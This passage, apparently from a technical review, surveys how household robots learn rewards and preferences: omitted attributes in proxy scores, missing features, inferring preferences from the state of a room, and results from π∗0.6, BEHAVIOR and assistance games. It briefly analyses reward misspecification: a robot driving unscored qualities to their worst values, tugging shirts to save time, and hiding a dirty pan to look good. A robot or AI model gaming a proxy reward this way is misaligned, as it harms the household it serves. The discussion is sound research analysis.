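| Later training | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best possible score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early training helps the household because tidiness and speed improve a lot while quiet and care decline only a little. The last step raises the robot's score by 0.1 but lowers the household's total by 1.9.

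Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute slightly and spend the time or effort it saved on something that counts. In the table, the lowest value is 0, which limits the damage. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation is guaranteed to push the household's total below any level one cares to name:

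- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit for what it costs as it increases, along with some technical conditions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. A robot in a hurry can break only so many glasses, but it could also leave a pan on a lit hob.

When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on which attributes the score includes or which training method the robot uses.

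A real robot may never get that far. Training stops at some point, and a penalty for straying from careful demonstrations keeps the policy near them. The model also assumes that the robot could always lower an omitted attribute without lowering any other. In a kitchen, a robot that puts plates down gently will usually be quiet too, so a score that includes care but omits noise would still prevent some of the noise.

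Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain for the household. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and unknown. The second is for people to keep changing the score. This fails if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone can react. If the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only where this raises the score, the household gains as long as the score covers the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, and the robot changes the home slowly compared with how often people check it. In the table, this means scoring tidiness and speed at the start and stopping when all four attributes reach 5.

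### When a feature is missing from the robot's inputs

Clips can differ on an objective that the robot's description of them leaves out, and further feedback may then do harm. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reports this effect in an experiment with a robot arm and 500 simulated users. The users differed in how much they cared about the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each user gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference comparisons.

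DemPref, an existing method, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance. It learned well when given all three features, but when one was missing, its behaviour got worse as it received more preferences. Mehta and Losey explain that it treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the other two.

For example, suppose the robot has no measure of distance from the ball. A user picks the clip in which the arm keeps away from the ball, and the arm is also higher in that clip. The robot can explain the choice only by height or by distance from the bowl, so it may infer that the user likes the arm to be high. If avoiding the ball usually raises the arm, each new answer strengthens this mistake.

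Mehta and Losey's method uses small neural networks that learn a reward directly from positions, without a list of features. It did worse than DemPref when DemPref had all three features, and better when one was missing. A short, complete list of features therefore speeds up learning, but a list for household tasks is unlikely to be complete.

### Preferences visible in the home

People often forget to mention what they already have, so a robot could look for it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the home as evidence of what its residents want, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact after people have walked past it for years, they probably care about it.

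Their method considers possible rewards θ that a resident might have been pursuing. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories τ that would have led to the current state of the room, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes the current room most likely, assuming that the resident usually, but not always, took good actions for that reward. The robot maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and its task reward.

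The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the resident could have broken the vase. Suppose a careless resident has a 10% chance of breaking it in any given month, and a careful resident has a 0.1% chance. After one year, an intact vase is 3.5 times as likely with a careful resident as with a careless one. After five years, it is over 500 times as likely. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody goes, both kinds of resident would leave it intact, so the robot learns nothing from finding it unbroken.

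Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. The first followed only the stated reward. The second added a penalty for any change to the room, and the third added one for actions that make some situations harder to reach, such as breaking a vase.

| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
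| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The same, with a toy train moving around | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when the reward mentions it | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
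| Keep the train supplied, when the reward doesn't mention it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase far from the resident's usual route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The penalty for any change led the robot to break the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up batteries, even though the household wanted it to use them. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot with such a penalty might buy coffee rather than make it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

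The method failed on the distant vase because the resident would have had no occasion to break it. When the robot did not know where the resident had started, it considered more possible routes, including some past the vase, and avoided breaking it.

These experiments gave the robot complete knowledge of how its world works, along with hand-picked features such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. Its method could use a single state produced by a skilled policy to reproduce a specific movement skill in a physics simulator. This is a step towards realistic settings, but a kitchen contains many more objects and reflects many people's actions.

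The state of a home also reflects what its residents failed to do. A messy room suggests that nobody cares about tidiness, but the residents may have asked the robot to tidy it because it is messy. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could report such conflicts and ask the residents about them. The room also contains no evidence about objectives that leave no trace, such as how loudly the residents usually stack their plates.

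### Questions about what people forgot to show

A robot that can detect where its information is weak can ask for more. Mehta and Losey did this with an ensemble of three reward networks, asking about pairs of trajectories for which the networks made confident but conflicting predictions. Across 500 simulated users, this worked better than choosing pairs at random.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from a person's demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop every time but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. Their method sorts the features of the task into three groups and sets the robot's initial beliefs about the weights accordingly:

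- Well taught, such as distance from the laptop. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- Poorly taught, such as distance from the person. The robot discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- Irrelevant, such as distance from an apple. The robot assumes a weight near 0.

An earlier method finds the poorly taught features from how much each feature varies in the demonstrations, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant. The robot then asks the person to compare the two trajectories whose answer should tell it most about the remaining uncertainty. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that. The probability of choosing A becomes

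P(A over B) = σ(Σₗ βₗ × wₗ × (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))

where φₗ is the total of feature l over the trajectory, wₗ is its weight, and βₗ is how much attention the person pays to it. After an explanation, βₗ is 0 for every feature the robot didn't ask about.

In simulation, the method was compared with standard questioning on two tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. The measure was the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The new beliefs improved this reward by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions on the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

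Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Both the new beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, although participants did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. This is a weakness for tasks with several objectives. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but results later declined because answers about one feature alone contain no information about how to weigh it against the rest.

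Merker and colleagues also tried the method with a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. The reward was meant to keep the knife away from the stove and the cat, and to keep the blade from pointing at the cat. Someone had to add the cat to the list of features beforehand, because the robot can only ask about features on that list. In the user study, the researchers told participants all four objectives and told the robot which features had been neglected in the teaching. The study therefore tested whether people can answer targeted questions, but not whether the robot can work out what to ask.

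The researchers showed the options in simulation because a real arm could hurt someone while demonstrating a bad option. A safety filter would prevent this, but it would also remove the dangerous options, so the clips the household compares would never differ in safety. Simulated clips of the robot behaving badly are therefore useful even if the real robot would never behave that way.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

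Even a feature on the list may matter only in some situations. A robot can pass directly over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. If the stove was always cold during training, the reward model's training data contains no evidence that distance matters.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates how much people value safety from how much a given distance affects it. For each feature, a small network takes the basic score and the full situation and produces an adjusted score. If moving away from the stove raises the basic distance score from 0.2 to 0.8, the adjusted score might also rise by 0.6 when the stove is hot, but it should not change when the stove is cold, so the robot gains nothing from a detour. The overall reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores, and its weights can stay the same when the stove heats up.

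To train these networks, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one respects a particular feature better. If the stove is off in both, the person should rate them equal on stove distance. In simulations with a robot arm, the researchers first gave their method and the other methods 100 training questions each. Their method then needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the others to reach the same accuracy on new rewards. With only five to ten comparisons, its advantage was up to 15%. The advantage shrank when all three features depended on context.

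Twelve people also used the method to teach how far a robot should stay from a stove and from a person while carrying a utensil. They rated the results higher after 50 questions than after 25, with little further improvement by 100. Six participants had roughly the same preference about distance from a person, and the other six described five variations. Seven broadly agreed about the stove, and the other five each wanted something different. A manufacturer could therefore supply a reasonable starting point, but about half of these people would have wanted to change it.

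Answering fifty questions for every feature that depends on context would be a lot of work for a family. In the simulations where the context varied continuously, the method also sometimes failed to learn that a feature doesn't matter at all in some contexts, such as when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to randomly chosen questions that missed important situations, and suggest choosing the questions more carefully.

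### Critics for successful attempts

The methods for targeted questions and context both need a list of features. A vision-language model could help write the list, because its training data contains a great deal about what people dislike. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such models can spot bad behaviour in attempts that achieve their goal. Its examples include a robot handing over scissors with the points towards the person and a robot opening a cabinet so forcefully that it could damage the hinge.

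One benchmark has 114 test cases built from 175 videos of 51 household tasks. Each case pairs videos of a task completed in an undesirable way with a video of the task completed satisfactorily. For safety, most of the videos show a person doing the task with a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot's gripper. A model received up to 30 frames from a video and described anything undesirable it detected, without a list of things to look for.

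OpenAI's GPT-4V identified 69% of the main problems that people had marked. Only 62% of its criticisms were valid, mainly because it described events that had not happened. When it received feedback on whether the events it described had occurred, over 98% of its criticisms were valid and it missed only slightly more problems. Guan and colleagues call this an ideal case, since it requires a reliable way to check each event. A robot could check some events with its own sensors, such as whether the gripper touched a plate.

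GPT-4V is several generations old, and current models probably do better. For subtle differences such as force, Guan and colleagues suggest showing the critic two attempts and asking which is better.

Criticisms in words also have an advantage over a single score, because people can check them. Guan and colleagues used them to revise a robot's program in five household scenarios, and suggest that they could add new features to a reward. For instance, a critic might propose a feature that human raters had not thought to name, and the household could then decide whether it matters. This seems safer than subtracting a point for every criticism, because at 62% validity, more than a third of those penalties would be unwarranted.

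### Requirements and preferences

Once somebody has identified an unstated objective, the designer has to decide whether the robot may trade it against others. A household might accept an open cupboard door if the table is ready sooner, but not a knife within reach of a toddler. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy, from soft ones, which the robot satisfies if it can. A planning program considers only plans that meet the hard constraints, then looks for one that suits the user. A weighted sum of objectives cannot guarantee that the hard constraints are met, because a plan the user likes enough could make up for breaking one.

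They tested this in a simulated apartment where a robot had to set a table. Setting it was the hard constraint. The soft constraints covered whether cupboards and other containers should end up open or closed, how many of them the robot should operate, and the order of the steps. A neural network had to infer all three preferences from a simulated user's answers to ten comparisons. An alternative method eliminated every set of preferences that contradicted an answer, then picked one at random from those left.

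The table shows how often each method got all three preferences right. The left column shows how often the user would pick the better of two attempts whose costs differ by 1.

| User's choices | Neural network | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 68% | 90% |
| Over 99.9% right | 65% | 53% |
| 73% right | 22% | 7% |
| 62% right | 17% | 6% |

Elimination works well only if the user is never wrong, because one mistaken answer can rule out the user's real preferences. The network tolerates slight inconsistency, but at 73%, the level that Narcomey and colleagues describe as typical, it got at least one of the three preferences wrong about four times in five. A real household would need to answer more questions, or the robot would have to check its conclusions before relying on them.

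The experiment also assumed that the robot already knew the hard constraints. This is reasonable for setting a table and for general rules such as a speed limit near people, but less so for rules specific to one home, such as keeping nuts away from a child with an allergy. If nobody tells the robot about the allergy, planning around hard constraints won't protect the child.

### Where this household keeps things

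Some preferences are too particular for any general rule. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 people where household objects belong. The data covers 1,799 objects in 268 categories. For each combination of category and room, ten people sorted the available surfaces and storage places by whether the object belongs there, might be found there in an untidy house, or would be implausible there.

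People agreed most about where to keep sports equipment, tools and stationery. They agreed less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in various places. For about 90% of the data, agreement was only fair to moderate on a standard scale, even after the researchers dropped the two least consistent answers out of every ten.

They used this data to test whether a simulated robot could tidy a house without being told which objects were out of place. A position counts as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. If six annotators in ten put cereal only in a cupboard and four put it only on the counter, a robot that leaves it on the counter is marked wrong, even in a home where everyone wants it there. The majority's answer hides the disagreement, as it does when comparisons are pooled from several raters. A second measure gives partial credit according to how many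 annotators agreed, but it still reflects the annotators' preferences as a group rather than those of a particular family.

Kant and colleagues built a robot controller that used a language model to choose where to put objects. It put 30% of objects in the right place when their categories had appeared in its training data, and 23% when they had not. Some of the failures were in exploring the house and finding objects, and language models have improved greatly since 2022, but a better model would still need information about the individual home. It could predict that most people keep painkillers in a bathroom cabinet, but not that one family moved theirs to a high kitchen shelf when their daughter learned to climb.

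The family's existing arrangement can supply much of that information. A robot that finds three boxes of medicine on the high shelf has good evidence about where to put a fourth. For objects the home has never contained, it can use the crowd's answers. A single box by the sink is more ambiguous, since someone may keep it there on purpose or may have forgotten it. The robot could find out with one question, whereas a wrong guess could leave medicine within a child's reach.

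## Results on whole chores, with and without a learned reward

Complete chores test both a robot's knowledge of people's preferences and its physical skill. To put away medicine, for example, a robot must know where the box belongs and carry it there without dropping it. The systems that attempt complete chores differ in how much they rely on a learned reward, and some don't use one.

### Minecraft tasks without a written reward

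Rohin Shah and colleagues launched BASALT, an early competition of this kind, in 2021. It took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build with blocks, and had four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's own style. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function, and they were not allowed to extract information from the game's simulator. Human judges watched videos of two entries and picked the better one, and a rating system similar to the one for chess players turned these choices into a ranking.

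The judges could therefore favour a house that suited its village, a quality the game does not measure. An early concern was that hand-written rules could solve simple tasks such as the waterfall without any learning, and this proved partly right. The 2021 winners wrote a program that fixed the order of the steps, and combined it with movement learned by imitation and a network that recognised situations. In 2022 entrants could start from a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing, but the leading entry still relied partly on scripts, and human players ranked well above it. The organisers had hoped to encourage learning from human feedback, but the leading entries relied mostly on imitation and hand-written structure.

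### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

By late 2025, a learned score was improving real robots at full-length chores. The clearest example comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for controlling robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start with a vision-language model that they have extended to produce movements, and train it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, they then repeat four steps:

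1. The robot practises. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how long the robot still needs to finish.
3. A program uses these predictions to check whether each action went better than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with a text label that gives the result of the check.

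The reward behind the value function is simple. Every step costs 1 point, except that the last step of a successful attempt costs nothing and the last step of a failed one costs a large constant. If the robot were certain to succeed, the value V of a moment would be minus the number of steps left. The check in step 3 computes what researchers call the advantage:

advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

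Suppose a shirt is half folded and the network predicts 2,000 more steps, or 40 seconds at 50 steps a second. If it predicts 1,900 one second later, the robot has made two seconds' progress in one, and the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 2,300 instead, the advantage is −350. This is Knox and colleagues' regret formula with the sign reversed, except that V here reflects the actual performance of the robot and its operators rather than that of the best policy.

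The value function helps to find the action that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket for the coffee) at a bad angle but struggles only later, when it tries to insert it. A good value function lowers its prediction at the moment of the bad grasp, which identifies the grasp as the cause of the failure.

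The label is the phrase "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they set it at about 10%. They always label an expert's corrections as positive, which assumes that the expert never makes things worse. When the robot works, its instruction includes the positive label. Freeform Preference Learning uses its scores in much the same way, with one number per objective instead of a single label.

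Both networks restart from their general versions after each round of practice because this avoids drift. Wolf and colleagues found the same for language models.

### Laundry, coffee and boxes

The table shows what practice added to a policy that had already learned each task from demonstrations.

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked | 200 seconds | 50% more items per hour, with success above 90% |
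| Button-up shirts | Folded and stacked | 500 seconds | Over twice as many per hour, with about half the failures |
| Double espresso | Every step done, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 200 seconds | Over twice as many per hour, with about half the failures |
| Packaging boxes | Assembled, labelled and stacked | 600 seconds | Twice as many per hour after two rounds |

The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 types of laundry in training. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Another spent more than two hours folding 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it, about two and a half minutes per item.

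The T-shirt task is the cleanest evidence that the learned score helped, because the policy improved over two rounds of 300 attempts without any expert corrections. But a good score was not enough by itself. Amin and colleagues also used the same practice data to train policies with two standard methods that rely on such scores, and both policies folded far fewer items per hour.

### What the score counts

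This training signal covers success and speed. Raters judge several aspects of quality in each attempt, but Amin and colleagues merge those judgements into a single label of success or failure, so they combine the objectives before learning starts.

The robot can learn to avoid whatever the raters treat as a failure. To show this, Amin and colleagues chose a starting position from which the policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. They counted every such attempt as a failure, and after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This is impressive, but correcting this one fault took 1,200 attempts with a single orange T-shirt that started in the same position each time.

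Among successful attempts, only time matters. Suppose a robot can fold a shirt gently in 90 seconds or fold it in 80 by tugging at the seams. Both attempts count as successes, with totals of about −4,500 and −4,000, so training favours tugging. The same goes for noise, wear on the fabric and the way a particular family likes its shirts folded. (Demonstrations and corrections pull the other way if the people who provide them are gentle.)

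If a household asked raters to fail every rough attempt, an attempt with one rough tug would score the same as one that left the shirt on the floor, and successes could become too rare to learn from.

### Separate labels for speed and quality

The company's next general model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), was a step towards separate objectives. Its training data is labelled with the length of the attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the current stretch. People provide the quality and mistake labels. When the robot works, its instruction specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a time that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts would beat.

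This one model matched the success rates of the separate π∗0.6 policies for laundry, espresso and boxes, and it handled more laundry and boxes per hour. It was not trained to maximise a reward, but its training data included attempts that π∗0.6 had made during its own training, so it gained some of the benefits of the learned score. When Ai and colleagues removed the robots' own attempts from the data, performance fell on all these tasks. It also fell when they removed the labels. On T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality demonstrations improved a model trained with labels, but could make a model trained without them worse.

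A household could in principle ask this policy for slow, high-quality work, which the π∗0.6 reward can't represent. But quality is a single overall rating that mixes neatness with care. Ai and colleagues also note that faster attempts are often higher quality because they contain fewer mistakes. The data may therefore include few attempts that were slow because the robot was being careful.

The model follows unusual instructions better than its predecessors. Its training data showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, yet it could put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin when told to. Because it follows the object named in the instruction, it should handle the wrong object less often. A household would probably still want the robot to ask for confirmation before throwing away dishes.

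New chores remain difficult. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer completed only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to direct the robot, and this worked about as well as live coaching. Such coaching needs no reward, and a person could use it to teach care ("slowly, that one's glass") as well as the order of the steps.

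Physical Intelligence has continued to work on reinforcement learning. In March 2026 it published a method that improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data, so the emphasis is again on speed. In October, the company opened its latest models to other developers, who can upload data and adapt a model to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Whether such a robot handles glasses gently will depend partly on the data those developers upload.

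### A hundred chores in simulation

BEHAVIOR, Stanford's set of simulated household tasks, allows a broader comparison. Its first competition, in 2025, had 50 full-length chores, and the 2026 competition had 100. BEHAVIOR's *Past Events* lists 10,000 demonstrations for the 2025 chores, totalling more than 1,200 hours, or about seven minutes each.

The ranking uses the Q-score, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot has met. If the goal allows alternatives, the score is based on the one that the robot came closest to meeting. The Q-score can therefore handle a family's preference for keeping glasses and plates in separate cupboards when either cupboard will do for either item. It also gives partial credit, so a high score doesn't mean that the robot finished the task.

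| System | Chores | Q-score | Attempts fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2025 competition | The 50 from 2025 | 0.26 | – |
| Ninth-placed entry in 2026 | The 50 from 2025 | 0.37 | – |
| Ninth-placed entry in 2026 | All 100 | 0.45 | 27% |
| A²-MEAS | First 50 | 0.62 | 41% |
| RoboCoder-27B | First 10 | 0.43 | 22% |

The first row comes from Robot Learning Collective, the winning team, and the next two from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). The A²-MEAS result is from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). *RoboHarness* (2026), the source of the last row, tests a model that writes code to control the robot. The rows cover different sets of chores, so they don't form a ranking.

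Progress within a year has been fast. The 2026 entry beat the 2025 winner's score despite a shorter time limit, 1.5 times the length of the demonstrations instead of twice. But most attempts still don't finish the chore. The ninth-placed entry's unfinished attempts met only about 24% of their sub-goals on average, calculated from its two figures for all 100 chores.

Chores with many objects show the largest gap between partial and full success. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports three rounds of validation for the second-placed entry of 2026. In the last round, the robot had a Q-score of 0.90 on cooking hot dogs and finished nine times in ten. It scored nearly the same on putting away toys, 0.89, but finished only half the time. On tidying the living room, it scored 0.53 and never finished. Partial completion is still worth something when tidying a room, but may not be when cooking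 a meal.

RoboCoder-27B averaged 0.26 over five attempts at cleaning up plates and food, the chore most like clearing a dinner table. The individual scores would fit a chore with seven sub-goals if it met two of them in four attempts and one in the remaining attempt.

Teams that explain their gains give little prominence to learned rewards. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* credits continued training, demonstrations of 50 more chores, improvements to the model and bug fixes. It also compares the trained policy with OpenAI's Astra, which was given tools for observing and moving, on 14 chores that the policy had done badly. Astra scored 0.64 and the policy 0.11. Choosing chores that the policy had done badly exaggerates this difference, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

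*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) lets agents explore six long chores and write programs for them. After a run, the system reports which goal conditions the robot missed and suggests changes to the code. That report depends on the simulator, so in a real kitchen people or a reward model would have to judge the result.

The Q-score also omits much of what a household wants. If a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the toys, its score stays the same unless the vase is part of the goal. Speed affects the score only through the time limit. The 2025 tests varied the positions of the objects and the robot but included no new categories of object and no entirely new tasks, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry.

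### Robots in homes and laundromats

In September 2026, the robot maker Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model for humanoid robots. The robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without pre-training on Figure's data about human behaviour. Most of the improvement therefore came from this pre-training. According to the Chinese news report *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (IT之家, 2026), Figure rented the homes for the trials. The completion rate probably doesn't reflect whether a resident would have liked where the robot put things.

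In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a San Francisco pilot in which 1,000 households can pay Tau Robotics $30 an hour for a robot cleaner. The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, and each costs $50,000 to make.

Robots in service may rely on human help, and the best figures on this come from laundry. Weave, which builds robots for homes, runs earlier versions in businesses around San Francisco, where remote specialists step in until the folds are presentable. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports, citing a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, that a Weave robot worked on its own 92% of the time, or all but about five minutes of every hour.

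Weave's robots used a Physical Intelligence model that had learned by imitation, without the reward-based training of π∗0.6. In Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave reports that adding its own data to the model's pre-training halved interventions per load and cut missed grasps by 42%. The specialists also do part of a reward model's job, since they decide while the robot works whether a fold is good enough, and they can apply standards that nobody has written down. A family might accept this arrangement for towels, but it requires a stranger to watch through the robot's cameras. We also can't infer from 92% autonomy in one laundromat how often a robot would need help in a cluttered kitchen.

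### A robot that stays uncertain about the goal

All these systems settle what counts as good before the robot starts work. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot keeps learning about the goal during the chore. The robot and the person share one reward, but only the person knows it. The robot considers many possible rewards θ and updates their probabilities as it watches the person:

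P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(actions | θ)

It then chooses whatever has the highest average reward over all the θ that remain plausible.

This gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that someone forgot the box of medicine by the sink. Moving the box to the usual shelf is worth 1 if so, and −10 if someone keeps it by the sink on purpose. Moving it is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If interrupting somebody with a question subtracts 0.2, asking first is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the robot asks. If it were 99% sure, moving the box would be worth 0.89 and asking 0.79, so it would move the box without asking. A robot that maximises a fixed score has no such reason to ask, because the answer can't change the score.

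For years, assistance games worked only in tiny examples, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues made them work on a larger scale in 2025 with AssistanceZero. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person has in mind. The method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. It adds a network that predicts the person's next actions and the reward. AssistanceZero outperformed imitation learning and reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

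There is a strong case for using assistance games in homes. The robot can learn from what a resident does, such as moving a glass away from the table's edge, even if nobody compares two clips. It also has less incentive to look good, because it aims at what the person wants rather than at predicted approval. Hiding a dirty pan, for example, would earn it no reward under a correct model of the person's goal.

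But in an assistance game, the candidate rewards still have to represent several objectives. The answer in the medicine example depends on the values 1, −10 and 0.2, which weigh tidiness against harm and interruption, and a reward model would have to learn these same trade-offs. The robot cannot learn an objective that is missing from every candidate reward, however long it watches. The Minecraft game avoids most of this difficulty because every goal is a plan of which block goes where. A household goal would also have to include how gently the robot places each object, and several people would usually disagree about the goal.

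### A general model that directs ready-made skills

The other alternative involves no training on the chore. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a small library of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. When a person makes a request, Astra chooses a skill and a target, looks at the result, and chooses again.

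Huh and colleagues demonstrate two chores. In one, the robot gathers the coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen island and throws away the milk and juice cartons that have gone bad. In the other, a person has forgotten some medicine, and the robot works out which drawer it is in, fetches it and then discards a carton. Neither required training data from that kitchen or further policy training. Two demonstrations don't establish how reliable the system is. The robot is also slow, and the video of it taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

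Because this approach doesn't train a policy on the chore, no policy can learn to exploit a faulty reward for it. A family can add an objective by saying, for example, "the baby's asleep" instead of labelling hundreds of clips, and can replace the general model when a better one appears. Astra's score on the 14 difficult BEHAVIOR chores suggests that general models are already useful for deciding what to do next.

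The chores still involve several objectives, some handled by Astra and others mostly by the skills it uses. Astra has to decide which objectives matter in a given kitchen and how much, based on the request and what it learned in training about people's priorities. Nobody in the household can read or directly correct this weighting, although they can object to the result. Force, noise and speed of movement depend mostly on the skills. Huh and colleagues describe a shared interface through which the model supplies a target and receives the outcome. If a skill accepts only a target, Astra can identify a glass as fragile but cannot ask for a softer grip. Someone would have to add that option to the skill and then decide, by hand or with a learned reward, what counts as soft enough.
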